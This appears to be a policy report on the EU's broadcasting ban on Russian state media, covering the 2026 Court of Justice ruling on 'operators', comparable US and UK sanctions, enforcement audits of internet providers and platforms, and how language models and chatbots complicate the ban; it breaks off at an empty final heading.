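The EU's list of banned outlets has large gaps. RUSI points out that TASS and the newspapers Kommersant and Vedomosti remain freely available, although Lithuania and Estonia have banned some outlets that the EU has not. The list includes no Chinese state media. Norway and Switzerland adopted almost all the EU's sanctions against Russia, but not the broadcasting ban.

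### Four videos on a donation-funded blog

A German blog called Live-Ticker carried videos from RT's German channel four times in 2023. Prosecutors in Saarbrücken brought criminal proceedings against three people, whom the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) calls R, N and K. R, who writes books under the name Traugott Ickeroth, allegedly admitted responsibility for the site's editorial design. The site was free to read but asked for donations, and R and N received €60,038.65 between April 2022 and August 2023. German law punishes a breach of the broadcasting ban with three months to five years in prison, and with at least one year for people who act professionally.

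The regional court in Saarbrücken was unsure whether the ban applied to the three. The Commission's guidance at the time defined an operator as someone carrying on a "commercial or professional activity". A free site without advertising might be a private hobby, but €60,000 in gifts could amount to a living. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether a person whose website earns only voluntary contributions can be an operator.

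The judges answered on 2 July 2026 that such a person can. They began with the ordinary meaning of the word, which in this field covers any person or company directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public. They noted that most language versions of Article 2f say "operator" without the adjective "economic". The Council did write "economic operators" in the same regulation's rule on shipments of liquefied gas, so it could have limited the ban to businesses in the same way. The ban's purpose supported this reading, because an exception for unpaid publishers would let them spread RT's programmes freely. The judges also thought that donations make it harder to trace who is paying for a site and influencing it.

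R argued that a few isolated posts should not count. The Court replied that the regulation sets no minimum extent or duration, and that a minimum would encourage people to evade the ban by splitting up the material.

The Court called the Commission's guidance a working document with no binding force and found that it had added a condition that is not in the law. On 17 July the Commission replaced its definition with the Court's.

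The new definition is so wide that, read literally, it covers someone who posts one RT clip to forty followers, and only prosecutors' sense of proportion protects that person. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed a slightly narrower definition. He described an operator as someone who controls, directs or manages the broadcasting process, and wanted a reading that did not depend on the technology (Lester, 2026, *Advocate General Norkus opinion on meaning of “operator”*). Under either definition, whoever runs a site that software fills with articles is its operator.

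The ruling left the Saarbrücken court to decide whether to convict the defendants. Its interpretation also binds other national courts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (2026). The judges did not weigh the defendants' own freedom of expression because they had not been asked to.

### New domains, extracts and satellites

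The July revision changed only the answer about operators. The Commission wrote the others between 2022 and 2024, and they still show how it thinks the ban works in practice:

- Blocking a domain means blocking its subdomains. The ban also applies to new domains that a listed outlet runs or controls in substance, or that someone uses to get round the ban.
- Journalists may use extracts to show their audience what kind of information a listed outlet gives, provided they do so objectively and not as a way round the ban.
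- A European company may not sell satellite capacity that would carry a listed channel, even if the buyer and the viewers are all outside the EU.
- A distributor may not sell a package of channels if one of them is listed, and sales to public bodies get no exception.

The condition on journalists is awkward because an authority that applies the Commission's answer has to judge whether an article that embeds an RT clip reports objectively. Baade quotes the European Court of Human Rights as saying that authorities should not substitute their own judgment for the press's on how to report objectively.

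Applying the ban to satellite broadcasts outside the EU is also open to challenge. When the Council introduced the ban, it wrote of suspending broadcasts in the EU or directed at it, and a channel that a French satellite beams to Africa is neither. The Commission relies instead on another provision, which applies the regulation to every company incorporated in a member state, wherever it does business.

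### The asset freeze as a second ban

A different law, Regulation 269/2014, freezes the money and property of listed people and organisations and forbids anyone in the EU to make "funds or economic resources" available to them. The Council of the EU put TV-Novosti, RT's parent, on that list in December 2022. It has also listed individual propagandists, including four in April 2026, according to the Council's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine*. A Council framework from October 2024 adds similar measures against people behind covert operations.

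The Commission reads the freeze as another restriction on content. In its view, programmes are an economic resource because they can attract advertising. A platform that carries a listed person's videos or music, even for free, can be making economic resources available to that person, because the visibility can bring in advertising money or sell concert tickets. On this reading, a video service could breach the freeze by hosting a listed television presenter's videos even if the presenter's employer is not on Annex XV.

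This argument stretches the ordinary idea of a freeze, which is that nobody should pay or supply the listed person. The Commission says only that free distribution "can" have this effect. The argument is strongest for a channel under the presenter's own name and hardly works for a rewritten article that never mentions RT, because such an article brings RT no audience or income.

The EU has also used the freeze against Iranian state media. It listed Press TV in November 2022 under its sanctions for human rights abuses in Iran, but did not add the channel to Annex XV.

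### American and British sanctions

On 13 September 2024 the US State Department imposed sanctions on TV-Novosti and on Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group it treats as RT's parent. It acted under an executive order on Russia's harmful activities abroad, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Americans may no longer deal with either organisation or provide it with services. Three days later Meta banned RT from its platforms worldwide, citing foreign interference rather than the sanctions.

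Since 1988 this Act has given the president no power to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress widened this exemption in 1994 to cover any format or medium, and the statute's examples include publications, films and news wire feeds. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on the exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

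An American who reads RT's website, or reposts an RT article without any dealings with RT, is therefore very unlikely to breach the sanctions. The exemption might let a newspaper buy finished articles from a sanctioned agency, although a cautious bank could still refuse the payment. It offers less protection to people who work for the outlet, because the US Treasury has traditionally applied it only to works that already exist and has excluded substantive alterations and marketing. A Californian studio that RT hired to write and present new programmes would be providing a service to a sanctioned organisation.

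The EU has banned RT's content no matter who carries it, while the United States has banned business with RT without restricting most of its content. As a result, the question of whether a paraphrase still counts as RT content barely arises in American law.

British law targets the outlet's own accounts and sites. Since 2022, social networks have had to take reasonable steps to stop people in the UK from encountering material that a designated organisation uploads or shares. Internet providers have the same duty for its websites, and app stores for its apps. Ofcom enforces these duties, which have applied to TV-Novosti and Rossiya Segodnya since May 2022. They do not cover a stranger who re-uploads an RT video, unless the stranger is acting for RT. On the facts of the Saarbrücken case, a British platform would have had no duty under these rules to remove the four videos.

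### RT France goes to court

RT France, the group's Paris channel, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the ban. It denied spreading propaganda, called the ban a blatant violation of its freedom of expression, and argued that only the French authorities could regulate what it showed. The court rejected all of these arguments on 27 July 2022 in *RT France v Council* (case T-125/22), a judgment Baade's article analyses.

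The judges held that the Council has wide discretion in foreign policy and could use sanctions both to protect public order in the EU and to press Russia to end the war. They found that the ban respected the essence of the right to freedom of expression because it was temporary and reversible. RT France could still research, interview people and make programmes for audiences outside the EU. The judges thought milder measures, such as a warning label or a ban on only certain programmes, would have been less effective. Vetting a rolling news channel item by item was impracticable, and the Council had acted in extreme urgency.

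The judges also looked at what the channel had shown. RT France had presented the invasion as a "special operation" that NATO and Ukraine had provoked, and one of its banners placed a reporter in the "Republic of Donetsk". At the hearing, the company could not explain how the law guaranteed the editorial independence it claimed. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that all EU states have ratified, requires them to prohibit propaganda for war. The judges held that this prohibition covers propaganda justifying a war already under way.

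Baade finds the result convincing but thinks the judges should have said explicitly that only the prohibition of war propaganda can justify such a ban. Bias cannot justify one, because the press is free to be one-sided, and neither can ordinary disinformation, since nobody could close a tabloid for repeatedly getting facts wrong. Yet the ban covers everything a listed outlet produces, including reports unrelated to the war. The judges' practical reason was that nobody can vet a continuous channel, but this applies better to television than to a website, whose articles an authority could in principle examine separately.

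Some scholars dispute the ban's legal basis, because sanctions normally put pressure on someone outside the EU and the member states regulate media content at home. Baade answers that a sanction may also regulate media if its main purpose is foreign policy, and that the ban qualifies because the Russian state controlled RT France. Without that control, the ban would be domestic media regulation, and the Council would have had no power to adopt it as a sanction. Baade also doubts that a company controlled by a foreign government should have a right to free expression, but does not doubt that the people who pass on or watch its programmes have one. R, N and K may therefore have a better free-speech argument than RT does. According to RUSI, journalists' organisations including the International Press Institute and the European Federation of Journalists also criticised the ban.

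It is also unclear when the ban should end. The Council wrote that it should last until the aggression ends and until Russia stops its propaganda against the EU. RUSI treats these as two conditions that Russia must both meet. In Baade's account, the General Court decided that meeting one is enough, so a genuine end to the war would end the ban even if RT's reporting stayed the same.

### Moscow's reply

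Russian officials say the EU curbs free expression by banning media that challenge its view of the world. They deny that Russia spreads disinformation and accuse EU leaders of exaggerating the Russian threat for political ends, according to the Reuters report *EU imposes sanctions on two Russian entities* (Brice, 2026).

Russia has retaliated against each step. In February 2022, after German regulators banned RT DE, Russia closed the Moscow bureau of Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster. In June 2024, when the EU's ban on RIA Novosti and three others took effect, it blocked 81 European outlets. Ukrinform's *Russia blocks 15 European media outlets in response to EU sanctions* reports that Russia blocked 15 more in response to the February 2025 package. The European outlets had no prospect in a Russian court of the kind of hearing RT France received, in which judges examined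 its programmes. But the retaliation deprives Russian readers of sources that their government does not control, which is a real argument against adding outlets that few Europeans read to the EU's list.

### The talk show in ten languages

If the broadcaster in the first test case is RT, Article 2f covers the dubbed talk show completely. The programme is RT's own work under RT's own name, and it remains RT's when software dubs it into another language. Every European company that hosts, streams or indexes one of the ten versions contributes to broadcasting it.

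Until recently a new language could still cause trouble. The Council named RT's services one by one, and had to go back and add the Arabic and Balkan ones. A broadcaster that could launch a Polish or Italian service in an afternoon might have stayed ahead of a list that takes months to amend. In April 2026 the Council closed much of this gap with a new paragraph on "mirror entities". The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) extends the ban to the online content of an organisation that operates as a mirror of a listed outlet and meets at least two of five criteria:

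- its content or feeds are substantially identical to the listed outlet's;
- it keeps the branding, design or interface;
- the two have overlapping owners, controllers or managers;
- the listed outlet's users are redirected or migrate to it;
- it uses the same technical infrastructure, such as code, domains or apps.

A new RT service with RT's logo and management would meet two of these on its first day, without a decision by the Council. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* calls the paragraph a "catch all" clause against sites, accounts and domains that act as proxies.

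If the broadcaster is CGTN or TASS, nothing in Article 2f prevents the talk show from reaching every screen in Europe.

### Is a paraphrase of RT still RT's?

Suppose a language model turns an RT article about a missile strike into a new article in Dutch. The new article keeps RT's facts, their order and the conclusion, but none of RT's sentences, and it no longer names RT. Article 2f bans it if it is still "content by" RT.

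On a narrow reading, content "by" RT means only what RT itself makes, such as its videos, its articles and translations of them, and a new text is the work of whoever produced it. One reason to favour this reading is that breaking the ban is a crime in Germany, and people should be able to tell from the wording of a law what they can go to prison for. The German wording is especially poor here because it uses *durch*, which suggests that the ban concerns broadcasting by RT itself. Other language versions make the intended meaning clearer, and courts read them together, but a defendant could reasonably complain. The person who rewrites RT's content also has a right to free expression that RT may lack. And if no foreign state controls that person, the foreign-policy justification that Baade considers essential becomes weaker.

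The mirror clause also gives the narrow reading some support, though less than it first appears to. The Council described the clause as an expansion of the ban, and even a site with "substantially identical" content counts as a mirror only if it meets a second criterion. That condition would be odd if every paraphrase had been illegal since 2022. But the clause covers everything a mirror publishes, so it would add to the ban even if individual paraphrases were already illegal.

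The broad reading starts from the authorities' own paraphrases of the law. In its July ruling, the Court of Justice wrote of content "originating from" listed outlets, and the Commission writes of content "originating with" them. An article that a machine derived from RT's does originate from RT. The ban is meant to stop Russian war propaganda, which works just as well when reworded. The Court also refused to let people evade the ban by splitting up the material, and rewriting it is a similar tactic.

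None of this settles the matter, because the four videos in the Saarbrücken case were RT's own and the judges had no reason to consider altered ones. The broad reading would also treat every retelling of an RT claim as RT's content. Newspapers pick up claims from Russian outlets every day, and they would all depend on the Commission's tolerance for "objective" use of extracts. RT often repeats what TASS or the defence ministry has already said, so a publisher could claim that the model had rewritten TASS, which is legal, and this would be hard to disprove.

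| What someone publishes in the EU | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An RT video, unaltered or dubbed by software | Banned | Banned |
| A full translation of an RT article | Banned | Banned |
| An RT article that RT, or someone working for it, has rewritten | Banned | Banned |
| An RT article that an unconnected person has had a model rewrite | Allowed | Banned |
| A French magazine's article, rewritten with a pro-Russian slant by people unconnected with a listed outlet | Allowed | Allowed |
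| A news report that quotes RT to show what it claims | Allowed | Allowed if objective |

The main difference between the readings is in the fourth row. Translation is the easier case, since a translator reproduces the whole work. In April 2025 the Swiss weekly Die Weltwoche published a word-for-word translation of an RT article about Russian war crimes in Bucha, then deleted it within hours. Switzerland has no such ban, but RUSI reports that the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung considered the publication a breach of EU law, because Die Weltwoche addresses all German speakers and has a German web address. RUSI also says that the Commission's guidance treated verbatim republication of RT as a breach. That guidance is of little help in judging a text that shares no sentences with the original.

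Who did the rewriting matters more than how closely the two texts resemble each other. If RT's staff run the model, the result is RT's content even if it shares no phrase with the original. If someone else does the rewriting for RT, the regulation's circumvention clause applies. It prohibits knowingly and intentionally taking part in activities whose object or effect is to get round the ban, and it expressly mentions acting as a substitute for a listed outlet. The case is harder when an admirer rewrites RT on his own initiative. A court would probably look at how closely and regularly he followed RT, and at whether he removed its name to avoid the ban. Leaked prompts like those on the French sites would be valuable evidence of his purpose. If he produced only the occasional loose summary, the narrow reading should prevail, because a broader one would punish people for agreeing with RT.

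Article 2f does not always free the authorities from having to prove attribution, because for a rewritten article they may have to show who ordered the rewriting and why. The same uncertainty applies to a chatbot that summarises an RT article. Whether the company behind the chatbot counts as an operator is a separate question.

### The local paper and its sources

Whether the unbranded news site breaks the EU broadcasting ban depends first on which agency supplies its copy. If it is TASS, the site doesn't break the ban, even if it reproduces the text word for word. If it is RIA Novosti, the ban has applied since June 2024, and whether each article is illegal depends on how the ban treats paraphrase.

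The mirror clause would let the authorities ban the whole site without examining each article, but the site is designed not to meet the clause's criteria. It has its own name and design, and nobody redirects RIA Novosti's readers to it. A plain translation of the agency's feed would probably count as substantially identical content, but rewriting the articles avoids that criterion too, for about one cent each on the prices assumed earlier. Investigators would then have to prove both remaining criteria, common ownership and shared infrastructure. A domain registration like the one that exposed the Falsos Amigos network would establish common ownership, but they would still have to prove shared infrastructure.

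American and British sanctions are no more effective than the EU ban. American sanctions would matter only if a sanctioned organisation ran the site or bought services for it, and the British duty to block websites covers only those provided by a designated organisation.

The site's operators live outside the EU, so in practice the ban would fall on the European companies that host the site or show it in search results. Under the regulation, people are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking it. A company hosting what looks like a small Dutch newspaper can usually rely on this defence until an authority writes to tell it whose articles the site carries.

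## How well the EU ban has been enforced

Enforcement of the EU ban depends mostly on internet providers and online platforms, and neither group has applied it consistently. In 2025 the largest providers in six EU countries blocked fewer than a quarter of the website lookups that researchers tested, and X removed only one of 125 posts that other researchers had reported. Even so, people in the EU shared RT and Sputnik content far less in the months after the ban began, probably because few casual readers look for a blocked outlet.

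### How a provider blocks a website

A website has a name that people type and a numerical address that computers use to reach it. When someone opens a page, their device sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up the address. Internet providers run resolvers for their customers and can block a site by changing the resolver's answer. The site stays online, but the provider's customers see an error or a page explaining the block.

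This method is cheap and leaves other websites alone, but it is easy to get round. A customer can switch to a different resolver, such as the free ones that Google and Cloudflare run. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (Kristoff, Resing and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that these resolvers enforced the sanctions anywhere. Some phones, routers and apps use such a resolver by default, so their owners may bypass a block without knowing it. The outlet can also copy its site to a new name, and the provider's resolver will look up this mirror site as usual because it has no instruction to block it.

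A provider can instead block traffic to the site's IP address, which stops people whatever resolver they use. Kristoff and colleagues found that these blocks were the most complete but also the rarest. Several websites can share one address, so blocking it may also cut off sites unrelated to Russia.

Volunteers' tests detected blocking on 125 European networks, 87% of which blocked sites by changing the DNS resolver's answer. Only 32 networks showed customers a page about the block. On the others, people could not tell whether the law or a technical fault had stopped them from reaching a site.

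### The first eighteen months

Between August 2022 and September 2023, Kristoff and colleagues found some blocking in every EU country, but much less for outlets that the EU had listed later. At 45% of their measurement points, the resolver blocked at least one domain name of an outlet from the first round of listings. The share fell to 19% for the second round and 17% for the fourth. In Slovenia, they often found blocks on domains from the first round but none on those from later rounds. Even for RT's main English site, nearly a quarter of the networks that eventually blocked it took more than three months to do so.

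Providers also differed over which domains to block. Austrian providers blocked mirrors of RT's Spanish site, but Spanish providers did not. The German regulator's list named a test page under one RT mirror's domain but not the domain itself, so providers in Germany blocked the test page and left the mirror open. The regulator took two sites off its list after their operators had removed the sanctioned material, but a few German providers kept blocking them for months.

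### Eighteen providers in six countries

In *Holding the line* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, describes a broader audit that it carried out. On 1 June 2025 its analysts counted 26 sanctioned outlets and found 58 domain names that belonged to them. The EU's list had 32 entries by then, several of them language services of RT. The analysts chose the three internet providers with the most broadband customers in each of six countries and queried each provider's own DNS resolver once for each domain name. The providers blocked 247 of the 1,044 queries, or 24%.

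| Country | Domains blocked by its three largest providers, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 25 to 33 each |
| France | 14 to 28 each |
| Italy | More than two-thirds at one provider, none at the other two |
| Czech Republic | 17 at the strictest provider |
| Poland | No more than 9 at any provider |
| Slovakia | None |

One query per domain name is weak evidence about any single provider, because a company may run several resolvers and update only some of them, but the differences between countries are too large for that to explain. Blocking also varied by site. Nine of the 18 providers blocked RT's main site and eight blocked RIA Novosti's, but only one blocked Sputnik's English site, which had moved to a new name. Kristoff and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that few providers blocked the new name, so the change had protected Sputnik for about two years.

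These checks also tested the blocks under favourable conditions, because each query went to the provider's own resolver. When ISD let five queries for the Russian news site Lenta take their normal route through one German provider, the provider's resolver blocked three, but a Russian company's resolver returned the site's address for the other two. Five queries are too few to establish a general rate, but if that share held, a provider that blocked half the domain names would stop only about three lookups in ten.

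ISD then used the traffic-analysis service Semrush to estimate how many people visited the 58 domains. Ten had between one and ten million visitors a month worldwide, 13 had fewer than a thousand, and the median was about 47,300. Most domains drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a month from each of the six countries except Germany, where five domains had more than 50,000 visitors and three of these had several hundred thousand. In France one domain passed 50,000, and in Italy none passed 30,000.

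Germany had the most consistent blocking and also the most readers, while two of Italy's three largest providers blocked nothing and few Italians visited. RT has long had a German service and has no Italian one, so demand probably explains more of this pattern than blocking does. Several hundred thousand visitors to one site is around 1% of Germany's population. Semrush's figures are estimates, and they may miss Germans who disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). ISD also had no comparable figures from before the ban, so its audit can't show how many readers the outlets lost.

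The audit also covered X, where about 2,450 accounts published some 49,100 posts linking to the banned sites in May 2025, not counting reposts. Among posts in the six countries' languages, more than two-thirds were in German and over a quarter in French. RT's sites accounted for 74% of all the links. Accounts posted about 20 links each on average that month. Some had few followers and existed only to repost RT's latest articles. X had withheld most of the outlets' official accounts in the EU, but accounts linked to 11 outlets remained open. ISD considers that a bare link, with none of the outlet's content displayed, is not technically illegal under the EU's rules for platforms, so not all of the 49,100 posts would be violations.

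### Missing lists and a lapsed power

The sanctions law lists media organisations, but DNS resolvers block domain names. According to ISD, neither the EU's sanctions packages nor its online sanctions tracker gave the domains, so providers had to work them out themselves. The Commission's guidance that the ban also covers an outlet's new domains made this harder, because the domains keep changing. In April 2026 the Council added a clause with criteria for recognising mirror entities, but someone still has to tell providers which sites meet them.

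An internet provider that blocks a site the sanctions don't cover risks breaking EU net neutrality law, which normally forbids providers to discriminate between websites. The Dutch consumer and markets regulator, which enforces that law in the Netherlands, published a list of more than 200 banned Russian media sites to help providers comply with the sanctions, according to Telecompaper's *Dutch watchdog compiles new list of Russian media sites banned in EU*.

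The Dutch providers' trade association instead merged the lists of regulators in other countries into one with more than 700 entries. In *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires* (December 2025), Van der Sar reported that these included the Chinese social network Weibo, the Indian network ShareChat and pirate television services. Merging lists is a quick way to find more mirrors, but it also combines every regulator's mistakes.

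Slovak authorities have lost the power they used to make internet providers act on the EU ban, although the ban still applies to Slovak companies. In March 2022 the National Security Authority used the Cybersecurity Act to block four pro-Russian Slovak websites, including Hlavný denník, which reuses Lenta's articles. The Act allowed such blocks for only three months. Parliament extended the power until 30 September 2022 and then let it expire. ISD reports that people across Slovakia can now open both the four Slovak sites and the sanctioned Russian ones.

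### Mirrors that the outlets advertise

RT DE began promoting mirror sites soon after the ban. In November 2022 Timmermann reported for the German newsroom Correctiv that RT DE was advertising dozens of them and that the German authorities had not managed to shut them down (*With a few simple steps*). In February 2025, shortly before Germany's federal election, Maristany de las Casas and Reyes found that people could open more than a dozen through the country's three largest internet providers (*The achilles’ heel of EU’s media sanctions*, 2025). A year later Correctiv counted more than 20 that were available through the largest providers and appeared in ordinary search results, according to a report by the Ukrainian station Hromadske Radio, republished by InternetUA (*Telegram та дзеркальні сайти*, 2026). Mirrors have therefore stayed available for more than three years, though the counts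 used different methods and don't show whether the number is rising.

RT and Sputnik use their official social media accounts to share links that help readers get around the ban. *Catch Me If EU Can* examined every link that the outlets' official X and Telegram accounts posted in seven languages during 2024. The study, by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, found 308 links to mirror sites, duplicate or near-duplicate social media accounts, and podcasts. These links were common in German, French, English and Spanish, and much rarer in Arabic, Serbian and Portuguese, the languages of regions where RT and Sputnik are not blocked. The outlets therefore seem to use these workarounds mainly where the ban applies, which suggests that it hinders them.

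RT DE has joked about its mirror sites. One of its Telegram channels posted a picture based on a Soviet cartoon in which a wolf never catches a hare. The picture labelled the wolf as the censor and the hare as the mirror sites.

Podcasts have attracted less attention from regulators. The alliance found 70 links to professionally made Sputnik podcasts (29 in French, 26 in English and 15 in Spanish) on services including Apple and Spotify. Some of the podcasts do not mention Sputnik in the title or description. Listeners to *African Currents* learn who made it only from the host's introduction. The French series were aimed at Africa and the Spanish ones at Latin America, so Europeans were probably not their main audience.

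Telegram has blocked some of the sanctioned outlets' official channels and left others open. Iryna Subota, a disinformation researcher, checked 27 sanctioned outlets in 2025 and told Hromadske Radio that Telegram had blocked at least one channel for only 16 of them. An outlet may run dozens of channels for different languages and subjects, so even those 16 may still have been on the platform. Staff can also carry the material on their own channels. The alliance found that people in the EU could follow 34 Telegram channels belonging to RT Arabic journalists, although Telegram had blocked the outlet's own channel.

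### What happened when people reported violations

On 8 and 9 July 2025, researchers from two non-profit groups, Science Feedback and Alliance4Europe, reported 125 posts to X through its form for content that is illegal in the EU. Each report cited the same article of the sanctions regulation. According to Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored*, X removed one post and never acknowledged 53 of the reports. It replied to most of the others that it had found no violation of EU law. Seven replies came within two minutes, which suggests that software wrote them.

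The posts included RT programmes, links to mirrors, and material from Russian diplomats and RT's editor-in-chief. At least 16 came from sanctioned outlets' official accounts, which together had 2.2 million followers. The researchers chose posts that they considered clear violations. X might still have been able to dispute some of them, because the legal case against posts that only promoted RT's content is weaker than the case against posts that contained an RT programme. X also left the outlets' own accounts open, which this argument cannot explain.

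Ten of the reported posts belonged to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation run by a sanctioned company, the Social Design Agency. The one post that X removed was among them, and X cited "Scams and Fraud", not sanctions, as the reason. X refused to act on the other nine, though six of these disappeared within days. By then the operators had already abandoned the accounts, which they typically use once, so removing posts after days does almost nothing to hinder the operation.

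Enforcement on other platforms was also uneven. In 2024 Science Feedback and its partners rechecked accounts they had reported earlier that year. TikTok had acted on every report. On the other platforms, 83% of the reported accounts of sanctioned people and outlets were still open in the EU, and a new search found another 370 accounts that were official or spreading sanctioned content. TikTok's response shows that a large platform can act on such reports, and the researchers noted that platforms already detect copyright violations on a large scale.

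France has begun to put more pressure on the platforms. Its regulator, Arcom, has formally ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block accounts belonging to 54 sanctioned Russian media websites, according to Le Monde's *France orders Meta, Telegram, X to block Russian media accounts* (1 December 2026). If the platforms comply, users will no longer have to report these accounts one at a time.

### What the ban achieved

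The best evidence on the ban's effects comes from its first weeks and months. *Blocking the information war* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) studied 492 public Facebook groups in nine Western European countries that regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy material. These groups were among the most likely audiences for RT and Sputnik. The study counted links to the two outlets, including known mirrors, for three months before and three months after 2 March 2022. Sharing of these links fell sharply, while links to other pro-Russian outlets stayed about the same, so the groups did not simply move to a substitute.

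Some of the audience may have moved to Telegram. Among the 50 Telegram channels that the groups shared most, the number spreading pro-Russian claims about the war rose from 7 to 14. However, the study had no comparison group outside the EU, and the invasion would have drawn attention to such channels even without a ban. This increase was also modest compared with the fall in links to RT and Sputnik.

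The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026), which compared Twitter (now X) users in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy with users in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where people could still see RT and Sputnik there. The researchers used a language model to classify 677,780 tweets about the war, by 146,633 users, as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. The study period began on 22 February 2022 and ended on 15 March because Britain imposed its own restrictions on 18 March.

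Their main method compares users before and after the ban, inside and outside the EU, and with and without a connection to the banned outlets. Connected users were those who had interacted with RT or Sputnik, or with someone who had. Roughly, the estimate is:

(change among connected EU users − change among other EU users) − (change among connected non-EU users − change among other non-EU users)

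The first subtraction removes influences on all EU users, such as the arrival of refugees, and the second removes influences on connected users everywhere, such as a change in Russia's message. This leaves a 21.7% fall in pro-Russian tweets by connected EU users. A simpler comparison of all EU users with all non-EU users gives a 13.6% fall, but this figure is less reliable because other events in the EU could have contributed to it.

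Most of the overall fall came from posts that did not name RT or Sputnik, which made up nearly all pro-Russian output and fell by 13.1%. Other prolific pro-Russian accounts did not fill the gap. They reduced their pro-Russian posts by 14.5%, and readers did not engage with them more. EU users' tweets were also 17% less likely to cover the five subjects that RT and Sputnik emphasised most each day. Caesmann and colleagues conclude that the two outlets had supplied other accounts with ready-made stories and shown them which claims Moscow endorsed.

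This result may overstate the ban's effect, because mentions of RT and Sputnik rose by about a third outside the EU and connected users there may have received more Russian material than before. More importantly, the data stop after two weeks. An earlier version of the study, by Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, found that the slant of users who had interacted with the outlets returned to its previous level within those two weeks. The 2026 version uses a different sample and counts pro-Russian posts instead of measuring average slant, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but neither shows a lasting effect.

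The ban may also have slightly hurt the EU's reputation. In 2025 Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told half of them about the ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 of a standard deviation lower, a weakly significant difference. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the effect appeared mainly among people who placed themselves in the political centre.

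The evidence on the outlets' own accounts is mixed. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (Çetinkaya and Elmas, 2025) found that withholding an account cut its likes and reposts by about 25% and its daily follower growth by about 90%, but these figures come from an older group of accounts, many of them blocked in Turkey. For 38 Russian accounts that Twitter withheld in the EU and Britain, the paper found no statistically significant change overall. Most of those aimed at EU audiences gained followers more slowly, while some with readers elsewhere kept growing. Because the accounts were withheld only in the EU and Britain, a global total can hide a substantial loss there.

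The German legal scholars Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer write in *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen* (2026) that the EU sanctions have made RT and other Russian state media considerably less relevant in the EU. They were commenting on the Berlin Administrative Court's judgment of 30 June 2026, which upheld the German ban on RT DE's television channel four years after the court's provisional ruling.

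### Lost readers and displaced readers

People who used to see RT clips while scrolling through Facebook, or who came across its articles in a search, have no particular reason to look for a mirror site. Committed followers do, and they can learn of one from RT's Telegram channel. Santos Okholm and colleagues cite research that found the same pattern in China's censorship of Wikipedia, where frequent readers went straight to the blocked pages and people who had arrived by chance were the most affected. A similarly committed audience would explain why several banned sites still attract so many visitors in Germany.

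The ban may have made RT more attractive to some followers. ISD's *Banning RT and Sputnik across Europe* reports that conspiracy groups took the ban as a sign that elites were hiding the truth, and that their members shared instructions for getting around it. These people were already largely sympathetic, so the ban probably did more to harden their views than to win RT new readers.

On balance, the banned outlets lost more reach in the early months than they shifted to other channels, at least on the large platforms that researchers could observe. The evidence for the years since is much weaker. A new RT account on X drew about six million views in its first five days in June 2026, according to InternetUA, but nobody has published how many of those views came from the EU. The large platforms still matter most for casual readers, so if X fails to act on reports, that probably does more damage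 than a mirror site known only to RT's followers.

### Which failures AI makes worse

Most of the enforcement failures do not involve AI, and a small newsroom could have exploited all of the following gaps without it. Slovakia's blocking power expired because parliament did not renew it. Providers lacked lists of domains to block because the EU named organisations instead. X left RT programmes online after people had told it exactly where they were.

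Automation matters more for how quickly mirrors are launched and blocked. The number of mirrors open at any time is roughly the number launched per day multiplied by the days each one survives. If RT launched one a week and providers took 90 days to block each one, about 13 would be open at any time. If software let RT launch one every day, there would be 90. If providers then cut the blocking time to two days, there would be only two. Faster blocking can therefore offset faster launching, but it leaves less time to check for mistakes like the ones on the Dutch list.

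Copying a website or reposting every RT headline does not require generative AI. Language models help more with sites that must not look like copies, such as local news sites without state-media branding, which a regulator compiling a blocklist cannot immediately recognise. Machine translation also widens the audience for Russian-language sources that few EU residents could otherwise read. When Subota and colleagues in Georgia and Moldova examined more than 7,000 articles on the Pravda network's sites, between 85% and 100% of the original sources were in Russian, depending on the country. The Estonian pages included material from RT, Sputnik, NTV and Tsargrad, all of which the EU has banned.

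Generative AI may also weaken the effect that Caesmann and colleagues measured. In March 2022, sympathetic users posted less once they had lost a ready supply of finished stories in their own languages. ChatGPT was released that November, and anyone can now turn a Russian ministry's statement into a French or German post in seconds. A model cannot as easily replace the outlets' other function of showing supporters which version of events Moscow endorsed. Nobody has repeated the study with data from after 2022, so it is unknown whether banning another outlet today would reduce pro-Russian posting as much as the first ban did.

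## Chatbots as distributors of state media

An internet provider's block doesn't stop a chatbot, which reads websites from its own company's servers. Someone in Germany whose provider blocks RT can ask ChatGPT what RT published this morning and may well get an answer. Casual readers, who rarely look for mirror sites, can also come across a banned outlet by asking a chatbot an ordinary question about the war.

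### Training and retrieval

State media can enter a chatbot's answers through training or through retrieval. In training, a company collects a huge amount of text, much of it from crawls, which automatically copy large parts of the web. It removes duplicates and junk, then adjusts the model's internal values until the model predicts the next word of that text well. The finished model has memorised some passages but otherwise contains no articles that anyone could look up or delete. If the collected text included RT's articles, the company cannot simply remove them from the model, though it can train the model further to answer differently.

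In retrieval, when someone asks a question, the software searches the web and adds text from a few pages to the question. The model then writes an answer from that text, usually with links. The company can stop using a site by blocking its address, as a search engine can. Outsiders can often use the links to check where the material came from, but they can rarely trace an answer back to training data.

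### What the crawls contain

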